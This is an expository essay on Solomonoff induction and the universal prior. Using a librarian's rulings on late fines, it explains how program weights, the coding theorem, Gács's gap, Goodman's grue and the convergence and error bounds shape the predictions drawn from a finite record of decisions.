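# How a predictor built on the universal prior extends a record of decisions to new ones

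## The universal prior and the record of decisions

The universal prior is a probability distribution over sequences of symbols. It gives every computer program a weight that halves with each extra bit of length, and the probability of a sequence is the total weight of the programs whose output starts with that sequence. Ray Solomonoff devised it around 1960 as the basis of a general method of prediction, now called Solomonoff induction. The sequence can encode almost any data, such as weather readings, stock prices, or a person's choices. Given a list of past choices, the method assigns probabilities to future ones.

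Suppose a librarian rules on requests to waive late fines. Each request is a situation, s, which includes the size of the fine, the number of days overdue, the excuse and the borrower's history. Each ruling is a decision, d, which is 1 if the librarian waives the fine and 0 if the librarian charges it. After n requests, the record is the list s₁d₁, s₂d₂, …, sₙdₙ. Given a new request sₙ₊₁, the predictor has to assign a probability to each possible ruling dₙ₊₁.

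### Many rules fit the same record

The record alone does not determine the next ruling. An online tutorial, *An Intuitive Explanation of Solomonoff Induction*, illustrates the problem with the numbers 1, 3, 5, 7. The list of odd numbers continues with 9, but the formula 2k − 1 + (k − 1)(k − 2)(k − 3)(k − 4), where k is the position in the list, also produces 1, 3, 5, 7 and continues with 33. Multiplying the added product by a suitable constant can make the fifth number anything.

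A predictor can also be correct without having found the right rule, because rival rules can agree for a while before they differ. Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the digits 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, which fit both π and the fraction 355/113. Both continue with a 2, but the next digit is 6 for π and 9 for the fraction.

Suppose that the librarian's requests come in only 20 kinds and that the record covers 12 of them. A rule is a table with 20 entries, each either "waive the fine" or "charge it", and 2⁸ = 256 tables agree with the record. For any kind of request outside the record, the entry is "waive" in 128 of those tables and "charge" in the other 128. Someone who gives all tables equal weight therefore assigns probability one half to a waiver for every new kind of request, however regular the record looks. The "no free lunch" theorems, which purport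 to show that no learning method works for every problem, often start from such a uniform distribution. *Universal Learning Theory* (2011) points out that the universal prior also starts from a uniform distribution, but over the inputs to a universal computer, and that this change defeats the negative conclusion.

### Programs, machines and the Kraft inequality

A program, p, is a finite string of 0s and 1s on the input tape of a Turing machine, Alan Turing's 1936 idealisation of a computer with unlimited memory. The program's length, ℓ(p), is the number of bits in it. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, use a monotone Turing machine, which reads its input and writes its output in one direction only, so it can never change a symbol once it has printed it. The machine uses a separate tape for scratch work.

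A universal machine U can imitate every other machine. If we number the machines T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, and give each a code word I(i), then U, given I(i) followed by a string p, produces the same output as Tᵢ would from p alone. The universal machine used to measure program length is called the reference machine, and choosing a different one changes the lengths. Programs serve as the hypotheses. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue that programs cover essentially any process that science deals with. They also cover any policy on library fines that someone could spell out as an exact procedure.

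The weights assigned to programs must have a finite sum. If each of the 2ᵏ strings of length k has weight 2⁻ᵏ, every length contributes a total of 1, and the sum over all lengths is infinite. Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, recount that Solomonoff ran into this problem in his 1960 report and patched it with an extra factor that shrinks as strings get longer.

The cleaner remedy is a prefix-free code, a set of strings in which no member is the beginning of another, such as 0, 10, 110, 111. Any such set satisfies the Kraft inequality, which states that the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all members p is at most 1. The sum cannot exceed 1 because its terms are the probabilities of mutually exclusive events. If a fair coin is tossed endlessly, with heads for 1 and tails for 0, the probability that the series begins with p is 2^(−ℓ(p)). The series cannot begin with two different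 members, because one would then be the beginning of the other. In the example, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, K(x), is the length of the shortest program that produces x on the reference machine. Rathmanner and Hutter compare a number made of one thousand 9s with a random thousand-digit number. A one-line loop prints the 9s, while a program for a typical random number has to contain the digits themselves. The complexity of a rule is the length of the shortest program that carries it out. The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that produces x when given y as extra input. If the librarian waives every fine below two pounds and no others, the rulings may look like a jumble of 0s and 1s on their own, but their complexity given the requests is small.

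### From program weights to a prediction

With these pieces in hand the definition of the universal prior fits on one line:

M(x) = sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all minimal programs p whose output on U starts with x.

"Minimal" means that p no longer produces x if its last bit is deleted. This condition keeps the sum from counting the same program again with unused bits added to the end. It also makes the programs in the sum prefix-free, so M(x) never exceeds 1. M(x) is also the probability that the output of U starts with x when the bits on its input tape are chosen by random coin tosses.

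Rathmanner and Hutter derive the halving of weight with each extra bit from treating all inputs of some large length equally. If the length is 10 bits, each of the 1,024 possible strings gets the same weight. A 3-bit program that prints x will print x whatever 7 bits follow it, because the machine doesn't read them. So 128 of the 1,024 strings begin with that program, and together they weigh 1/8, which is 2⁻³. The same arithmetic gives 2^(−ℓ(p)) for any program and any overall length. Rathmanner and Hutter regard this as a fundamental justification of Occam's razor, the maxim that one should favour the simplest explanation, but that seems too strong. Giving every input to U equal weight leads to a bias towards simple rules, but giving every table of rulings equal weight left the librarian's next decision at even odds. The bias therefore depends on what is weighted equally, and the derivation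 assumes that choice without defending it.

To predict, one writes the record as a single string and divides:

M(d | record) = M(record followed by d) / M(record),

where the new request sₙ₊₁ already stands at the end of the record. (Written this way, a program has to print the requests as well as the rulings, a burden that a conditional form of the prior removes.)

A program is consistent if its output agrees with every decision in the record. Only consistent programs contribute to the two sums in the division. They keep their weights relative to one another, and the posterior weight of each is its share of their total weight. Suppose, unrealistically, that only three programs are consistent, with lengths of 10, 12 and 13 bits. Their weights are in the ratio 8 to 2 to 1. If the 10-bit program predicts a waiver for the next fine and the other two predict a charge, the probability of a waiver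 is 8/11, or about 73%.

This prediction is a mixture, an average over all programs by posterior weight. Someone who trusted only the shortest program would have predicted a waiver with certainty. Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007), in *Algorithmic probability*, trace the mixture to Occam's razor and to Epicurus's maxim of keeping every hypothesis that fits the observations. The weight of a consistent program never falls to zero, but a long program starts with very little.

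### Deterministic programs and probability rules

A real librarian may waive seven borderline fines in ten with no pattern that anybody could find. It therefore seems that the hypotheses should be probability rules, which give a probability to each possible ruling, rather than programs with one fixed output. The predictor can be built this way by taking a weighted sum of ν(x) over all computable rules ν, where ν(x) is the probability that ν gives to the string x and each rule has weight 2^(−K(ν)).

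The two constructions come to the same thing, and the proof by Wood and colleagues is short. Every program that produces output on U consists of a code word I(i) followed by a string p. Collect all the programs that share a code word. They have the factor 2^(−ℓ(I(i))) in common, and what is left over is the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over the strings p that make Tᵢ print x. But that sum is just the chance that Tᵢ prints x when its input consists of coin tosses, and so it is a probability rule. Hence

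M(x) = sum over i of 2^(−ℓ(I(i))) × (probability that Tᵢ prints x from random input).

The Tᵢ include every computable probability rule. Earlier authors had shown that the two constructions agree up to constant factors. Wood and colleagues proved that the constructions define exactly the same class of priors, so each mixture over probability rules is the M of some universal machine, provided that a program can approximate the mixture's weights from below.

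In the librarian's case, the code word specifies the policy, and the bits after it determine the outcomes that the policy leaves to chance. A program for "toss a fair coin over borderline requests" needs one more bit for each borderline ruling, and each bit halves the program's weight. The probability rule likewise loses a factor of two whenever it gives a ruling a chance of one half. Noise in the decisions therefore needs no separate treatment.

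Every term in the sum is positive, so M(x) is at least as large as any single term. For every computable rule ν, there is therefore a fixed positive number w such that M(x) ≥ w·ν(x) for all x. This property is called dominance, and the proofs that M predicts well rely on it.

### Missing probability

For an ordinary probability distribution over sequences of 0s and 1s, the probabilities of x0 and x1 add up to the probability of x. For M they add up to less. Some programs print x and then halt, or run on forever without printing anything more, and their weight counts towards M(x) but towards neither continuation. A function that may leak probability in this way is a semimeasure. (Strictly, the mixture over probability rules takes in every semimeasure that a program can approximate from below, the computable rules among them.)

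If we add to the three programs above a fourth, of 13 bits, that prints the record and the new request and then stops, a waiver has probability 8/12, a charge 3/12, and neither 1/12. Some probability is always lost this way, however long the record is. Wood and colleagues prove that the share of M(x) lost at x is at least a constant times 2^(−K(m)), where m is the length of x. They take each program for x and put a short string in front of it that stops the run after m symbols. The resulting programs all stop at x, and their weights are lower than the originals' only because of the added string's length.

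One can rescale the weights of the continuations at every step so that they add up to 1, without changing the ratio between them. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, note that the normalised prior still dominates and so predicts just as well. Solomonoff insisted on normalisation and argued the point at length with the mathematicians Leonid Levin and Robert Solovay, while Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi hold that it has its own theoretical weaknesses. A librarian who has to rule one way or the other would naturally use the rescaled figures, 8/11 and 3/11.

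No program computes M exactly, but a program can approximate M(x) from below. It runs all programs in parallel and adds 2^(−ℓ(p)) to a total whenever some program p has printed x, so the total rises towards M(x).

### Where the theory came from

Solomonoff raised the problem of continuing a sequence at the Dartmouth summer meeting of 1956. According to Gács and Vitányi, the computer scientist John McCarthy wondered whether a machine that had printed the start of a sequence would give a reasonable extrapolation if it carried on. The idea went no further that summer. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, Solomonoff (1964) based prior probabilities on the lengths of inputs to a universal Turing machine, though with "few rigorous results", according to the abstract. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* credits the 1964 work with the ratio M(xy)/M(x),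 in a rougher form than today's. The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov arrived at the complexity measure independently in 1963 and 1964. Levin then gave the clean definition of M and proved its dominance, and in 1978 Solomonoff proved that the predictions converge on the truth for any computable source. Marcus Hutter later extended the theory from prediction to action with AIXI, an idealised agent that chooses its actions using a universal mixture.

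In 2011 and 2012 the computer scientist Paul Christiano tried to formally define a person's judgement. Such a definition has to cover decisions the person never made, so it became important to understand how a predictor extends a finite record to new cases.

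## Why the simplest consistent programs carry most of the weight

Under the universal prior, a program k bits longer than another has 2⁻ᵏ times the other's weight. A record of decisions eliminates the inconsistent programs but leaves the ratios between the others unchanged, so the shorter of two consistent programs keeps the advantage it had in the prior. A consistent program with ten extra bits has about a thousandth of the other's weight, and one with twenty extra bits has about a millionth.

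The mixture keeps every consistent program, whereas Occam, as Rathmanner and Hutter read him, advised keeping only the simplest. If the shortest consistent program holds nearly all the weight, the two approaches give nearly the same predictions, and working out what that program does next shows how the predictor will extend the record. The shortest program's share of the weight depends on how many longer programs also fit the record and how much longer they are.

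### Four programs for forty decisions

Suppose the librarian has ruled on 40 requests and four programs are consistent with the rulings. Each program receives the requests as input, so it has to produce only the rulings. Rule A is 30 bits long. Rule B, a different policy that gives the same 40 answers, is 35 bits long. The third is a switching program, which changes from one rule to another partway through. It follows A through decision 40 and gives the opposite of A's answer from decision 41 onwards. It is 42 bits long, with A taking 30 bits and the description of the switch taking 12. The fourth is a lookup-table program, which stores the 40 rulings. It is 60 bits long, with 40 bits for the rulings and 20 for the instructions that read them out and determine the output after they run out.

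| Program | Length in bits | Weight relative to A | Posterior weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 30 | 1 | 96.9% |
| Rule B | 35 | 1/32 | 3.0% |
| A, reversed from decision 41 | 42 | 1/4,096 | 0.02% |
| Lookup table | 60 | about 1 in a billion | about 0.0000001% |

If B agrees with A on request 41, the predictor gives A's ruling a probability of 99.98%. If B disagrees, the figure is 96.9%.

The lookup table does badly because the record is long and takes many bits to store. After n rulings a table needs about n + 20 bits, so it would tie with A at ten rulings, and at five rulings it would have 32 times A's weight. Tables lose weight relative to A even though the ratio between any two consistent programs is fixed, because every pattern of stored answers is a separate program, and each new ruling eliminates the half of them that stored the wrong answer in that place. The predictions of different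 tables also tend to cancel out. A table that waives every fine once its stored answers run out is about as long as one that charges every fine, so tables hardly affect the prediction even when they hold most of the weight.

Hutter (2007) argues in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* that a theory's prior weight depends only on its complexity, not on when someone thought of it. Someone who tries to get around the penalty by fitting a theory to the record has to include the record in the theory, which makes it long, so "cheats are automatically penalized". Because the penalty is only for length, rule A keeps the same prior weight even if a person comes up with it after studying the 40 rulings for a week.

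### When longer programs add up

The longer programs can together outweigh the shortest one, because each extra bit halves a program's weight but nearly doubles the number of programs. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* gives the count. If each length had only one program, the shortest would weigh at least as much as all the longer ones combined, since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never exceeds 1.

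According to *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021), about 2^(n − K(n)) halting programs have length n, up to a constant factor, where K(n) is the complexity of the number n. Each has weight 2⁻ⁿ, so their combined weight is about 2^(−K(n)). For n = 1,000, K(n) is at most about 17 bits plus a constant. A single 1,000-bit program has a negligible weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, but all the 1,000-bit programs together have something like one part in 130,000 of the total. Long programs as a group therefore matter a good deal before the predictor takes the record into account.

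The record eliminates most programs. If the librarian had ruled by tossing a coin, any given program would have had one chance in 2⁴⁰ of matching all 40 rulings. Fewer than 2³¹ programs are 30 bits or shorter, so the chance that at least one of them matched would be below 1 in 512. For programs of 36 bits or less, the chance would be below 1 in 8.

Programs can also match the record for reasons other than luck, and then there may be many of them. For example, 64 rival rules of 36 bits each might also be consistent with the record. Each has only 1/64 of A's weight, but together they equal A, since 64 × 2⁻³⁶ = 2⁻³⁰. Adding them to the four programs above lowers A's posterior weight from 97% to 49%.

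The 64 rules' effect on the prediction depends on whether they agree with one another about the next request. If B sides with A on request 41, the probability of A's ruling is about 51% when all 64 oppose A, 75% when half do, and 99% when only one does.

Crowds of this kind typically arise when a text leaves a blank that can be filled in many ways. Suppose a 30-bit text leaves a blank for six more bits, and each of the 2⁶ = 64 ways to fill it gives a working rule. The text might amount to "follow A, except for requests of kind j", where the six bits specify one of 64 kinds of request that the record doesn't contain. (In practice the wording of the exception would take some bits of its own, so the crowd would weigh less than A.) All 64 rules fit the record, but each departs from A on a different kind of request. For any particular new request, 63 of them agree with A, so the crowd mostly supports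 A's prediction.

The programs in a harmful crowd would all have to give the opposite of A's ruling on the next request and differ only on later ones. The blank then has no effect on the next ruling. If the machine prints that ruling before it reads the blank, the first 30 bits alone form a program that produces the record followed by the opposite of A's ruling. For request 41, the crowd of long programs therefore amounts to a single short rival to A. Short programs would still dominate if every crowd came from a shared text in this way, but 64 programs could in principle agree on the next ruling without having any text in common.

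### The coding theorem

Leonid Levin's coding theorem limits how much weight a finite object can gain from having many long programs. Let m(x) be the summed weight of all programs that print x and then halt. The shortest of them has length K(x) and contributes 2^(−K(x)), so m(x) is at least that large. The theorem states that m(x) is also at most a constant times 2^(−K(x)), with the same constant for every x. So if many long programs together give x a large weight, x must also have a short program.

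The proof in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* constructs the short description:

1. Run all programs in parallel and keep a running total of the weight found so far for each object.
2. Whenever the total for x passes a new power of two, say 2⁻ᵏ, cut a fresh piece of length 2^(−k−1) from the line between 0 and 1 and label it x. The pieces labelled x have a combined length below m(x), and the m(x) of all objects add up to at most 1, so the line never runs out.
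3. Take the longest piece labelled x, which is at least about a quarter as long as m(x). A binary string of at most −log₂ m(x) + 4 bits is enough to point to an interval inside it.
4. To decode the string, run the same process again until a piece appears that contains the interval, and read off the label.

The decoder is one fixed program, and its length accounts for most of the constant. Because of this constant, the theorem can rule out a very large number of equally short rivals but not a small number. The 64 rivals together weigh as much as one program six bits shorter, so the theorem implies nothing about them if the decoder is longer than six bits, as any realistic decoder is. If 2¹⁰⁰ programs of the same length all printed one object, however, there would have to be a program for it shorter by about 100 bits minus the length of the decoder.

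It also covers only programs for the same object. A policy for 20 kinds of request is a finite object, a table with 20 entries, so rewriting one policy in a million ways cannot add much to its weight. *Lecture notes* shows that the number of shortest programs for any object stays below a universal constant. But the alternatives to A are different policies that share only the 40 recorded rulings and perhaps the next one.

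### Gács's gap

Bounding the combined weight of those rivals requires a similar theorem for growing sequences. The monotone complexity of x, Km(x), is the length of the shortest program whose output starts with x. Suppose M(x) always stayed within a constant factor of 2^(−Km(x)), and let x be the record followed by a charge. Then all the programs that predict a charge, however much they differed later, would together weigh at most a constant times as much as the shortest of them.

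Levin conjectured that the length of the shortest program for a string x always stays within a constant of −log₂ M(x), the length at which a single program would account for the whole weight of x. Péter Gács disproved this in *On the relation between descriptional complexity and algorithmic probability* (1983). For any number c, there are infinitely many strings x whose shortest program is at least c bits longer than −log₂ M(x), so the total weight of x is at least 2ᶜ times the weight of its shortest program.

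The line-cutting construction is hard to apply to sequences because the piece of line for x must contain the pieces for x0 and x1, which must contain the pieces for their own continuations. The builder must therefore divide the line before the final totals are known. A short program needs one large piece, but roughly speaking, a division that suits the early totals may leave only scattered fragments for a continuation that gains weight later.

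Km(x) cannot exceed −log₂ M(x) by much. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* bounds the excess by the complexity of −log₂ M(x) rounded to an integer, plus a constant. Hutter (2003), in *Sequence Prediction based on Monotone Complexity*, gives a looser bound of 2 log₂ Km(x) plus a constant. If the shortest program for x has 1,000 bits, the looser bound allows an excess of about 20 bits, ignoring the constant, so all the programs for x together could have about a million times the weight of the shortest one.

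Suppose the shortest consistent program that disagrees with A on the next request is k bits longer than A, and all the disagreeing programs together weigh 2^g times as much as that one. The programs that agree with A weigh at least as much as A itself, so the odds in favour of the opposing ruling are at most 2^(g − k) to 1. When all 64 rivals disagree with A, k and g are both 6, which makes the odds even. If the shortest opposing program had 1,000 bits and A had 900, k would be 100 and g at most about 20, so the opposing programs would have a negligible effect on the prediction unless the constant were enormous.

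So A largely determines the prediction when it is shorter than the shortest competing program by clearly more bits than the allowance for the combined weight of many competing programs. A difference of five or six bits guarantees very little, and the 97% in the 40-decision example depends on the assumption that only four programs fit.

Levin also proved a positive result, which Hutter includes in the same list. If a sequence comes from a computable probability rule, then with probability 1 the gap along that sequence stays below a fixed bound that depends on the sequence. A librarian with a computable policy is therefore unlikely to produce the strings that Gács found. The result is of limited use for prediction, though, because a prediction compares the weight of the record followed by a waiver with the weight of the record followed by a charge. Only one of these strings begins the sequence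 that the librarian actually produces, and Levin's result doesn't cover the other.

### Programs that change their rule

For every consistent program, there are others that match its output until some future decision and then differ. No record can rule them out before that decision is made. Hutter's 2007 paper calculates their weight in the simplest case, a run of identical decisions.

If the librarian has waived every fine so far, the probability that decision n will be the first charge is 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor. Hutter proves the lower bound by giving every program that prints the run of waivers a companion program. The companion consists of a fixed instruction, the shortest code for n, and the original program. It runs the original for n − 1 decisions, prints a charge, and halts. Every companion is longer than its original by the same amount, about K(n) bits, so the companions'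 total weight is about 2^(−K(n)) times that of the originals. The proof covers all the programs together, so it doesn't require identifying the shortest one.

The upper bound uses the strings made of n waivers followed by one charge, for each n. None of these strings is the beginning of another, so their probabilities under M add up to at most 1. These probabilities are therefore weights on the numbers n, and a program can approximate them from below. By the reasoning behind the coding theorem, no such weights can exceed 2^(−K(n)) by more than a constant factor.

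The switching program's 12 extra bits in the 40-decision example fit this. A standard upper bound on K(n) is log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n plus a constant. For n = 41, the two logarithmic terms total about 10 bits, which leaves 2 for the instruction to reverse the ruling.

The probability that the predictor assigns to a change at decision n depends on how easy n is to describe. A typical number around one million has 20 binary digits with no pattern in them, so a program must specify those digits and how many there are, which takes about 20 + K(20) bits. The number 1,048,576 is 2²⁰, so a program can specify 20 and raise 2 to that power, which takes only about K(20) bits. Because of this 20-bit difference, after a million identical rulings the predictor gives a change at decision 1,048,576 about a million times the probability of a change at a typical number nearby, up to a constant factor.

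For ordinary numbers, the predictor behaves much like older methods. Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) that a run of n identical events will end at the next one. Laplace believed the sun had risen for 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, so he put the chance that it would not rise the next day at 1 in 1,826,215. For most n, 2^(−K(n)) is also at most 1/n. The spikes at simple numbers occur only with the universal prior.

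Hutter calls these simple numbers "magic" and argues that the spikes are less absurd than they look. Engineers expected software to fail on 1 January 2000, the number of cells in an early embryo follows the powers of two, and the number of petals on some flowers follows the Fibonacci sequence. The Kraft inequality also limits the sum of 2^(−K(n)) over all n to 1, so the spikes cannot be both high and frequent. An observer who doesn't know exactly when the sequence began has to average over possible starting points, which smooths out the spikes.

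The defence works better for some sequences than for others. Librarians do change their policies at round dates, but n counts requests, and nobody at the library knows or cares which request is number 4,096. The predictor still gives a change at request 4,096 a higher probability than one at request 4,093, because a program can specify 4,096 more briefly. That difference has nothing to do with how libraries work.

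The limit on the total also bounds the combined weight of all the simple switches away from A. If each switch adds 2 bits for the instruction and K(n) bits for the number, then the switches for every n from 41 to infinity together weigh at most a quarter as much as A. Their combined weight shrinks slowly as the record grows, however, because a switch at decision 10¹⁰⁰ takes few bits to describe and no record that anyone could collect would rule it out. The predictor can therefore assign a high probability to A's answer for the next ruling long before it assigns a high probability to A holding for ever.

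Hutter's result is weaker for less regular records. The lower bound holds for every record, so the predictor is never more certain than 1 − 2^(−K(n)), up to the constant. The upper bound is multiplied by 2 raised to twice the length of the shortest program for the sequence. With rule A that factor is 2⁶⁰, so the bound is uninformative until K(n) passes 60 bits, because no probability exceeds 1. A switch can also depend on a feature that no earlier request had, in which case the program doesn't have to specify a number.

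### Goodman's "grue"

The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the same difficulty in the 1950s with an invented word. Something is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before time t, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald anyone has examined before t is both green and grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but they imply different colors for emeralds first examined after t. Goodman asked what justifies projecting "green" into the future and not "grue".

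The program "A, reversed from decision 41" is a grue-like version of A. Both programs match all 40 rulings, so the record does not distinguish between them. The ratio of 4,096 to 1 between them comes entirely from the prior, because the switching program needs extra bits to specify where it switches. This gives an answer to Goodman's question, which is that "grue" takes more bits than "green" because its definition has to mention t. The difference is small if t is a round number, and much larger if t is an arbitrary second of an arbitrary year.

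Goodman objected to answers of this type. A thing is "bleen" if it is blue and examined before t, or green and not examined before t. For a speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words, a thing is green if it is grue and examined before t, or bleen and not examined before t, so the definition of "green" is the one that mentions t. Similarly, one could build a reference machine on which the reversal at decision 41 is the default, and on that machine the switching program would be shorter than A.

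This objection shows that the universal prior can't solve the problem from nothing, since someone has to choose its reference machine. But "green" and "grue" are fully symmetric only if we consider a single value of t. Suppose "green" has weight w on some machine. Versions of "grue" with different values of t make incompatible predictions, so their weights add up to at most 1, and at most 1/w of the infinitely many versions can have as much weight as "green". A machine can therefore give more weight to a switch at a few chosen times, but not to switching in general. Goodman's own solution, which he called entrenchment, was that people project the words they have successfully projected in the past. For programs, this would mean choosing a machine whose basic operations resemble the ones people already use.

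### Records with exceptions

Real decisions rarely follow a short rule without exception. Suppose the librarian has made 1,000 rulings and a simple rule matches 900 of them. As a program with fixed outputs, the rule is inconsistent with the record, so it is excluded. The program that replaces it contains the rule and enough information to correct the 100 errors.

That information takes fewer bits than one might expect. Treat the rule as a probability rule that gives its own answer a chance of 90% at each request. A ruling with probability q costs −log₂ q bits, so each of the 900 regular rulings costs 0.152 bits and each of the 100 exceptions costs 3.32 bits. The total is 137 + 332 = 469 bits. One can get the same figure from the entropy function,

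h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 0.469 at p = 0.1. A program can spend less than one bit on a ruling because it encodes all of them jointly. It assigns each possible sequence of 1,000 rulings an interval as long as the sequence's probability, and then points to the right interval, much as in the proof of the coding theorem.

The complete program contains the rule, 469 bits to specify the exceptions, and about ten bits to state how many there are. With a 30-bit rule, its length is about 509 bits. A lookup table for the same record takes about 1,000 bits, so the prior gives the program with the rule roughly 2⁴⁹⁰ times as much weight. Less accurate rules save much less. A rule that is right 60% of the time saves only 29 bits over the same 1,000 rulings, which is about the length of a 30-bit rule.

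We can count bits in the same way to decide whether to add a clause to the rule. Identifying one exception by its position takes about 10 bits, since there are 1,000 positions, but shortens the list of exceptions by only about 3 bits. A program that adds a separate clause for each exception is therefore longer than one that leaves the exceptions in the list, and gets less weight. But suppose a single clause, such as "waive the fine if the borrower was in hospital", accounts for 50 of the 100 exceptions. Listing the remaining exceptions then takes 286 bits instead of 469, so adding the clause shortens the program if the clause takes fewer than 183 bits.

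Noise changes what "the simplest program" can mean, because the shortest single program that fits the record has one definite continuation and cannot represent a 90% chance. Hutter examined a predictor that replaces M(x) throughout with 2^(−Km(x)), the weight of the shortest program alone. Program lengths are whole numbers, so this predictor can only give probabilities of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If the librarian waives borderline fines at random with a probability of 3/8, the prediction is off by at least 1/8 every time, however long the record becomes. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 allows some other values, such as 1/3 and 1/5, but the error is still at least 1/12 when the true probability is 5/12.

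Errors of this size can lead to bad decisions. In one of Hutter's examples, the best of three possible actions has an expected loss of 3/8. Someone who relies on the rescaled figures always chooses one of the other two, at an expected loss of 2/5. Yet for typical sequences from a computable source, the weight of the shortest program is within a constant factor of M(x). Hutter concludes that two priors can be close and still give different predictions, because a prediction is a ratio and a constant factor is enough to distort it.

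When records are noisy, the dominance argument has to be about probability rules, each representing the family of programs that begin with its code word. At request 1,001, nine tenths of the family's weight goes to the rule's own answer and one tenth to the opposite. The dominant rule has the smallest sum of K(ν), the complexity of the rule ν, and −log₂ ν(x), the code length of the record x under that rule. Statisticians call this sum a two-part description length.

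Hutter notes that the best two-part total always stays within a constant of −log₂ M(x), so Gács's gap disappears. But this holds because M itself belongs to the class of rules, since a program can approximate it from below. The single rule that matches all the rules combined may therefore be M, their mixture.

In the librarian's case, the lead is so large that this hardly matters. If no competing rule comes within a few dozen bits of the 30-bit rule, the predictor gives that rule nearly all the weight and gives the rule's answer to the next request a probability of about 90%. The other 10% is the rate at which the librarian makes exceptions, and a longer record of the same kind would not reduce it.

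## How many decisions the predictor can get wrong

Nobody can list all the programs that compete with the librarian's real policy, although the 40-decision example was simplified to have a complete list. We can still bound the number of errors the predictor makes, because each error removes competing programs. The bound depends only on K, the length in bits of the shortest program for the librarian's policy on the chosen reference machine.

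### At most K mistakes

Suppose the librarian follows an exact policy. As in the earlier example, programs receive the requests as input and need only produce the rulings. Before each ruling, the predictor considers the programs consistent with all past rulings. It adds up the weight of those that would waive the fine and the weight of those that would charge it, and guesses the ruling with more weight. The librarian then rules, and the predictor discards the programs that disagree with the ruling.

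When the predictor guesses wrong, the programs that drop out weigh at least as much as those that stay, so each mistake removes at least half of the weight. All programs together weigh at most 1 at the start, so at most 2^(−m) is left after m mistakes. The program for the librarian's real policy never drops out, so at least its weight, 2^(−K), is always left. Hence 2^(−K) ≤ 2^(−m), so m is at most K. Learning theorists call this the halving argument.

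With a 30-bit policy, the predictor makes at most 30 mistakes, whether the librarian rules on a thousand requests or ten million. The limit is the same if the librarian has options beyond the original two, such as halving the fine. The correct ruling still has no more weight than the one the predictor guessed, so each mistake removes at least half of the total weight.

The limit cannot be much lower than K. A librarian could rule the opposite of the predictor's guess on each of the first 1,000 requests and waive every fine after that. The predictor would get all 1,000 wrong, though a lookup table of about 1,020 bits produces exactly these rulings.

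We can also limit how often the predictor is unsure. The product of the probabilities it gave to the librarian's actual rulings is M(record), which is at least 2^(−K), so the code lengths of those rulings add up to at most K bits. A ruling given a probability of 90% has a code length of 0.152 bits, so with a 30-bit policy the predictor can give the correct ruling a probability of 90% or less at most 197 times. Rathmanner and Hutter similarly state that the probabilities given to the wrong rulings add up to at most K ln 2, or about 20.8 for a 30-bit policy.

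### Solomonoff's convergence theorem

If the librarian waives 70% of borderline fines at random, even someone who knows this will guess wrong on three borderline requests in ten, and the number of mistakes has no limit. Solomonoff's theorem therefore compares the predictor's probabilities with the true ones. Let μ be the probability rule that the librarian actually follows, and let K now be the complexity of μ. Then

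sum over t of E[(M(waive | record before t) − μ(waive | record before t))²] ≤ (K ln 2)/2,

where E is the average over all the records that μ could produce, weighted by their probabilities. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, give the limit as K ln 2 because they add the squared errors for both possible rulings. The theorem assumes nothing about the librarian except that a program can compute μ.

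The proof starts from dominance. M is a mixture that includes μ with weight 2^(−K), so M(x) ≥ 2^(−K) μ(x) for every record x, and therefore

ln(μ(x)/M(x)) ≤ K ln 2.

The next step divides this total among the individual rulings. If the true probability of a waiver is p and the predictor gives it q, the relative entropy of that prediction is

D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

(We rescale M so that its two probabilities add up to 1, which preserves dominance.) D is zero when p and q are equal and positive otherwise. The ratio μ(x)/M(x) is a product with one factor for each ruling, so its logarithm is a sum with one term for each ruling. The average of each term, given the record so far, is the relative entropy of that prediction. This is the chain rule for relative entropy. The expected relative entropies of all the predictions therefore add up to at most K ln 2, however long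 the record becomes.

The last step uses a standard inequality, 2(p − q)² ≤ D(p, q). For example, if the true probability is 0.7 and the predictor gives 0.5, the left side is 0.080 and the right side is 0.082. Replacing each relative entropy with twice the squared error and dividing by 2 gives the theorem.

For a 30-bit rule, the limit on the summed squared error is 10.4. A prediction that is off by 0.1 contributes 0.01, so the expected number of predictions that are off by more than 0.1 is at most 1,040. Poland and Hutter also show that the chance of more than 10,400 such predictions is below one in ten. The number of predictions that are off by more than a given margin is finite, however small the margin, so the predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1.

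The theorem also limits how many more errors the predictor makes than someone who knows μ. Hutter showed in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* that the predictor makes a finite number of errors if the informed person does. Otherwise, the excess grows roughly as the square root of the informed person's errors. It follows from Poland and Hutter that the expected excess is at most 2K ln 2 + 2√(E·K ln 2), where E is the informed person's expected number of errors. If a librarian with a 30-bit rule departs from the usual answer in 10% of 10,000 cases, E is 1,000 and the expected excess is at most about 330 errors.

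In this case a direct calculation gives a tighter bound. The likelier ruling always has a true probability of 90%, so the predictor guesses the other one only if its probability is off by at least 0.4. That can happen at most 65 times on average, since 10.4/0.16 = 65. Each time, the chance of an error rises from 10% to 90%, so the expected number of extra errors is at most 52, even over ten million requests. The square-root term matters only when many requests are close to a toss-up, where guessing the less likely ruling barely raises the chance of an error.

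### Following only the shortest program

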